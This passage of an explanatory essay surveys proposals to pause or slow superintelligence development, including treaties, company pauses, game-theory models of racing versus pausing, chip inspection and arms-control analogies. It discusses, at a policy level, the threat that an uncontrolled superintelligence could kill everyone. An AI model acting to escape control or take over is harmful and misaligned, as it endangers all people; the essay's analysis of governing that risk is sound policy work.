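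Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose the strictest delay. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow modern AI systems without understanding them, and that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They expect trial and error to be useless because nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it. They want a worldwide treaty, with no end date, that puts powerful chips under international monitoring and forbids research into more capable AI. They suggest eight of the best chips of 2024 as a safe threshold, above which owners would have to accept inspection.

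They mainly want the delay to give biologists time to find ways of making people more intelligent, rather than to give today's researchers longer to solve the problem. The more intelligent people might eventually work out how to build a superintelligence safely, or judge that nobody should. If this required a new generation, the children would have to grow up and train as scientists, so the delay would last at least about 25 years. One way of producing such children, editing embryos, is itself under a moratorium.

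The AI Futures Project is closer to this group than its list of one-year measures suggests. Lifland recommends pausing research on more capable AI as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years. Under this plan, if the talks failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

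### What binds anyone in December 2026

These delays are all voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own pauses and can shorten them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei credits with encouraging embedded evaluators, consists of voluntary commitments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but does not require them to wait. In September, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

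| Delay | Length | What would end it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | About 6 days | A repaired filter and further security tests | Over |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | The company's own satisfaction with its progress | Voluntary, under way |
| Anthropic's wait before research use | 14 days per model | The calendar | Voluntary experiment |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days per model | The calendar, unless an agency extends it | Proposal |
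| AI Futures Project's research lag | Perhaps 9 months per model | The calendar | Proposal; similar rule in the SB 27 bill |
| AI Futures Project's compute cap | About a year in total | A longer-lasting regime | Proposal; similar rule in the SB 27 bill |
| ControlAI's 2024 plan | About 20 years | New institutions and a better science of AI | Proposal |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No date | Scientific consensus and public support | No legal force |
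| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | No date | Knowledge of how to build it safely | Proposal |

### Are the short delays too short?

Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. If he is right, a delay of a few months would mostly postpone the disaster. The benefit depends on whether the delay removes the remaining danger at closer to Gan's rate of 8.3% per month or the Binder example's rate of about 5% per year, both used earlier.

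| Total delay | Danger removed at Gan's rate | Danger removed in the Binder example |
|---|---|---|
| 37 days (a 14-day wait per model) | 10% | 0.5% |
| 126 days (a 60-day wait per model) | 30% | 1.7% |
| 2 years | 88% | 9.5% |
| 20 years | Almost all | 63% |

At the faster rate, Amodei's proposed law would be valuable and his extra two years would remove most of the danger. Two years would achieve little at the slower rate, and only the long proposals would make a large difference. Nobody has measured the rate, which one would need to know to be confident that 60 days is enough or that 20 years is necessary.

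Short delays have another use, which the table leaves out: Lifland, despite his criticism, thinks the 14-day wait is good practice for longer ones. A company that has never kept a new model out of its own research will learn what that involves, and a government could later extend the existing rule. But the practice is useful only if longer waits follow. Amodei himself worries about slow politics, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A legislature that slow could not schedule a hearing within 14 days.

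Some readers doubt that Anthropic is giving up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. Constantin puts the latest transfer at more than 100 people, including several of the company's most senior capabilities leads, which would be unlikely if the slowdown were fake.

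### Do the long delays give up too much?

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. At today's death rate, about 1.2 billion people would die during a 20-year delay. If Amodei is right and the delay prevented these cures, a large share of those people would have lived longer without it. Bostrom's timing models rarely favour waiting 20 years unless the initial danger is high or a successful launch would add much less to people's lives than he assumes.

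A long stop might also prevent the research that is supposed to end it. If scientists learn about dangerous behaviour mainly by studying capable models, as Amodei argues, a treaty that freezes AI at its present level will eventually leave them with little more to learn. Leicht adds that it looks like a blunder to halt progress and resume it later in a worse position, for instance when chips are cheaper and more people can build dangerous systems. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their plan relies on smarter people rather than smarter models. That is consistent, but it replaces one unproven technology with another, and people would have to wait for both.

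A better reply about the benefits, for advocates of a ban, is that if a superintelligence built soon would probably kill everyone, the cures it might have found were never really available, and delaying it deprives people of very little. Most advocates also want to ban only superintelligence, not all AI. Under the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, companies could keep using today's models and specialised ones for designing drugs. A patient who died during the prohibition would lose only what a superintelligence would have added to those tools. That loss could be small if existing AI can already speed up most medical research, or several centuries of life if only a superintelligence could find a cure for ageing.

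## Can a long delay be enforced?

A twenty-year delay achieves little if one laboratory ends it in the third year. Some restrictions still work despite violations. Factories in eastern China illegally made CFCs in the 2010s, but the ozone layer kept recovering, only slightly more slowly. A single release of the soil bacterium, however, would end the delay for everybody. The same is true of superintelligence if one uncontrolled system could cause the catastrophe.

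Suppose ten governments and companies could each break such a delay, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep to the delay for fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If only two could break it, the chance would be 37%. For the delay to have an even chance of lasting that long with ten, each would need to have less than a 0.14% chance of breaking it in any year. The one that breaks it need not be reckless, because the ten will disagree about the danger, like the company's ecologists, and whoever thinks it smallest has the strongest reason to go ahead.

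### Two rivals and a pause

The formulas and most of the numbers in the following game come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). Two countries each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth another 4, which the countries split equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets all 4. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause and 40% if either races. For example, if both pause, each country's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

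| A country's payoff | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| If it pauses | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| If it races | 2.2 | 1.0 |

A joint pause is stable because both countries do best in it. But a country that expects its rival to race should race too, because it gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.4 by pausing. A joint race is therefore also stable, though worse for both. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. With these payoffs, a country should pause only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

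The result depends on how dangerous it is to race alone. Gan puts that danger at 20%, which makes racing alone worth 3.2 and pausing alone worth 0.6. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Once the danger reaches 34%, a country no longer gains by racing while the other pauses, so a government that becomes more worried about superintelligence also becomes easier to trust to keep a pause.

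*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula has no term for a disaster that destroys both countries. The paper assumes that governments fear defeat more than extinction, on the grounds that defeat is the more immediate threat.

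Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, leave that question open. They set the chance that racing causes a catastrophe at 15% and vary how bad governments think it would be relative to the value of winning. If governments think it mild enough, a race is the only stable outcome, especially when the two countries are nearly level. If they think it terrible enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, the countries may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the other races for a small chance of overtaking it. A pause becomes easier if the winner's advantage is smaller or if nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

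Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium looks limited now, but they think it is growing as people worry more. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll is evidence about American voters, but a moratorium also depends on what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe.

### What inspection changes

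In the trust dilemma, inspection helps even if it often fails. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering a secret race in time for the other country to join it, in which case both get 1.0. Cheating on a rival that pauses is then worth 1.6 on average instead of 2.2, and pausing while the rival cheats is worth 0.7 instead of 0.4. Ignoring the cost of the inspectors, a country should now pause if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to pause, down from 67% without inspection.

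*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the same point in general terms. In a trust dilemma, a country never needs to be certain that the other side will cooperate, so a treaty does not need the almost perfect verification that advocates of racing often assume. Verification might only have to create some initial trust, which would grow as both sides kept the treaty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that countries would have less reason to cheat on a verified agreement because a defector would find it hard to build a large lead.

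Inspection can also remove the incentive to cheat in the prisoner's dilemma. With Gan's figures, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough, because the expected payoff from cheating is then no more than the 2.5 that a country gets by complying. That is a weak safeguard against extinction, however, because a country that miscalculated and cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of not being caught in time.

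The threat to resume racing must also be believable. In one of Gan's scenarios, an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A country that caught its rival cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race, so the prospect of being caught would not deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research.

A long pause also becomes harder to enforce as it goes on, a problem Gan calls the agreement's clock. In his main example, one country is six months behind and makes 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and a secret programme that starts later can use them all. After one year of pausing, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7.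 Inspectors therefore have to catch cheating faster and faster, and after 18.9 months the necessary inspection costs more than either country gains from the agreement.

| Change to the main example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 months |
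| The follower has as many chips as the leader | It cannot start |

Gan chose the monitoring cost and the value of winning for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates, and it suggests that a pause of decades would be hard to enforce. But in the model, enforcement has a time limit only because the number of chips keeps growing, so a treaty that froze the stock of chips as well as the AI would remove that limit.

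The model leaves out a political drawback of inspection. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves a country is complying can also endanger its security. For example, an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is idle may also learn how to attack it.

### Bombs, germs and chips

Past attempts to control weapons suggest that governments can hold back a technology more easily if few people can make it, if making it requires rare and visible materials, if it stays expensive, and if armies can do without it.

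| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | The most advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | States with large industrial programmes | Many states, perhaps small groups | A few companies, mainly in the United States and China |
| What inspectors can look for | Plutonium, enriched uranium and the plants that make them | Little that a vaccine factory lacks | Chips, data centres and their power supply |
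| Cost | Still high | Falling | High, but falling for any given ability |
| Military value | Very high | Doubtful for most armies | Potentially very high |
| Inspection | Routine in most countries | None under the treaty | Only proposed |

Nuclear control has been a partial success. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make and hard to hide. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear plants around the world, and only nine states have the bomb. But the states that wanted it most were not delayed for long. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States used one, and would have needed only another year or two without its spies. The world has survived having nine nuclear powers because owning a bomb doesn't set it off. If building a superintelligence could itself cause the catastrophe, a treaty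 with nine exceptions would not be enough to prevent it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Even routine inspections might not have uncovered everything, because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon.

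Like uranium, AI chips are easier to track than germs. The most advanced AI needs huge numbers of them, in buildings that use as much power as a city. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that two countries could jointly monitor the gates of data centres within two years, to check that nobody moves chips in or out. The START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union used a similar method at missile factories.

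It is harder to find out what the chips are used for, since the same chips can serve customers or train a more dangerous model. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors continuously check how owners use large data centres. Measurements of power, heat and network traffic would provide further clues.

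Counting chips works only while a dangerous system needs a lot of them. Suppose such a system needs 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms halve that number every year. After ten years it would need about 100, and after 14 years about six, which is below the limit of eight that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for unmonitored owners. A treaty could forbid research on algorithms, as theirs would, but a few people with a whiteboard are much harder to find than a data centre. Enforcing a long delay on AI may therefore resemble nuclear control at first, but become more like biological control as dangerous systems need fewer chips.

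### How a pause could backfire

Even a popular pause might do more harm than good. In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Most fall into five groups.

During a long delay, developers could continue working in secret or in countries that refuse to cooperate, and governments that accuse each other of cheating could end up in conflict. The simplest answer is for the leading developer to pause alone and resume before anyone overtakes it. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, but he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, if there is a clear leader at all. He also sees some hope for a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

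Chips and algorithms may also keep improving while AI models are paused. Developers could then leap ahead when the pause ends, and nobody would have had practice with the systems in between. In the worst case, the pause would last until dangerous AI could run on home computers. A treaty could prevent much of this by covering chips and algorithms too, but enforcing it would be far more intrusive. A speed limit on AI development avoids the sudden leap because development never stops completely.

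If governments exempt national security from a delay, the danger is militarisation. Work would shift to secret projects with more destructive aims and less public oversight. An international ban without exemptions would solve this, but armies will fight hardest for the national security exemption. Campaigning for a delay could also intensify the race to develop the technology. This problem has no good solution, because it is difficult to warn that a technology could take over the world without making it sound militarily useful.

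Supporters of a pause may lose credibility if it comes too early and nothing happens, or if their warnings are ignored and no disaster follows. People may then refuse to pause when it matters. Badly written rules could reduce safety work to paperwork, and angry campaigning could lead to extremism among campaigners and a backlash from AI companies. A pause with a narrow purpose is less exposed to these risks. In 1974, biologists asked for time to write safety rules, and they kept their reputation even though the danger turned out to be small. Bostrom adds that a failed campaign can still do some good, for instance by attracting money to safety research.

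A temporary stop may become permanent. Bostrom compares people deciding whether to launch to a swimmer at the edge of cold water, who sincerely intends to jump but always wants one more minute. This could happen even if everyone's preferences are consistent, because if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few decades, each new group will choose to wait. An expiry date would help, since someone would have to argue for each extension. Competition also makes endless postponement unlikely, because a rival will eventually go ahead.

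That last safeguard disappears if enforcement works. A pause that anyone can break will probably end too soon, but a fully enforced worldwide ban would leave nowhere for the work to resume. On the impersonal view, even a small chance of that outcome matters a great deal.

### The price of perfect enforcement

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what it would take to prevent a catastrophe that almost anyone could cause. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. Halving their number might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take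 thousands of such people or just one.

The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce some technology that almost certainly devastates civilisation, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or an economic collapse of similar severity. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

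Bostrom illustrates the necessary policing with a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output. Some global authority would also have to make every government take part, since a single careless country could endanger all the others.

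Such a system could itself be a catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show a different way to live. He says little more about these dangers, which he considers well known, and does not say whether the protection would be worth them.

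The danger of tyranny can be included in the same calculation as other dangers. Suppose that enforcing a delay adds a 0.1% chance each year of a permanent tyranny, which we count as an existential catastrophe. In the main example of Binder's model, where launching today carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, this doubles the background risk. The best delay falls from 65 years to 51, and the total risk with the best delay rises from 8% to 13%. A long delay would still be much safer than launching immediately.

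Enforcing a ban on dangerous AI today would not require anything like the freedom tag, because inspectors can watch buildings instead of people. Bostrom himself suggests targeted measures where possible, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. But if dangerous AI systems came to need fewer chips, inspectors would have to watch more people, so enforcing a ban for fifty years rather than five might involve searching homes as well as inspecting data centres.

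### The obstacles in 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported slowing AI development. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance about the others. Investors add to the pressure against slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the week of the announcements.

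The law may make such assurances risky. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four paying subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on 18 September. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when three of them endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Their lead lawyer says AI could kill everyone if powerful companies control its safety through private agreements.

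American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors, not similar opinions, so the subscribers will have to show that the companies did more than express the same view in public. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage detailed talks. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations, while Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The subscribers say they do not object if the companies ask for regulation or for an exemption. A delay adopted by one company alone or imposed by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem, but President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

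The most common objection to a long delay is rivalry with China. In September 2025, about a month before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that the United States would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Martin describes a widespread belief in the industry that somebody will build whatever can be built, which would make an indefinite pause impractical.

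By contrast, *The Manhattan Trap* considers the prospects for verification strong, and Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to become steadily more plausible. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the pessimists mostly have in mind a unilateral or permanent stop, while the optimists are discussing a joint pause with inspectors. Neither side has shown that a joint pause could last for decades.

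How long the United States could pause without China depends on its lead. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the leader is four to eight months ahead and a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Assuming a six-month lead, he puts the chance of global catastrophe at 80% in a race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both sides do. So for the first year, China's agreement would add almost nothing. These figures assume that whoever finishes first can protect everyone from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79% instead of 7%.

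Slowing down alone at the wrong time could be worse than not slowing down. In the same scenario, a cap on monthly risk that binds only the leader raises the global danger from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. If better security halved the rate at which the leader's methods reach the follower, the leader could pause for 15 months instead of 12, and the risk would then be 18%. A longer pause would need China's agreement.
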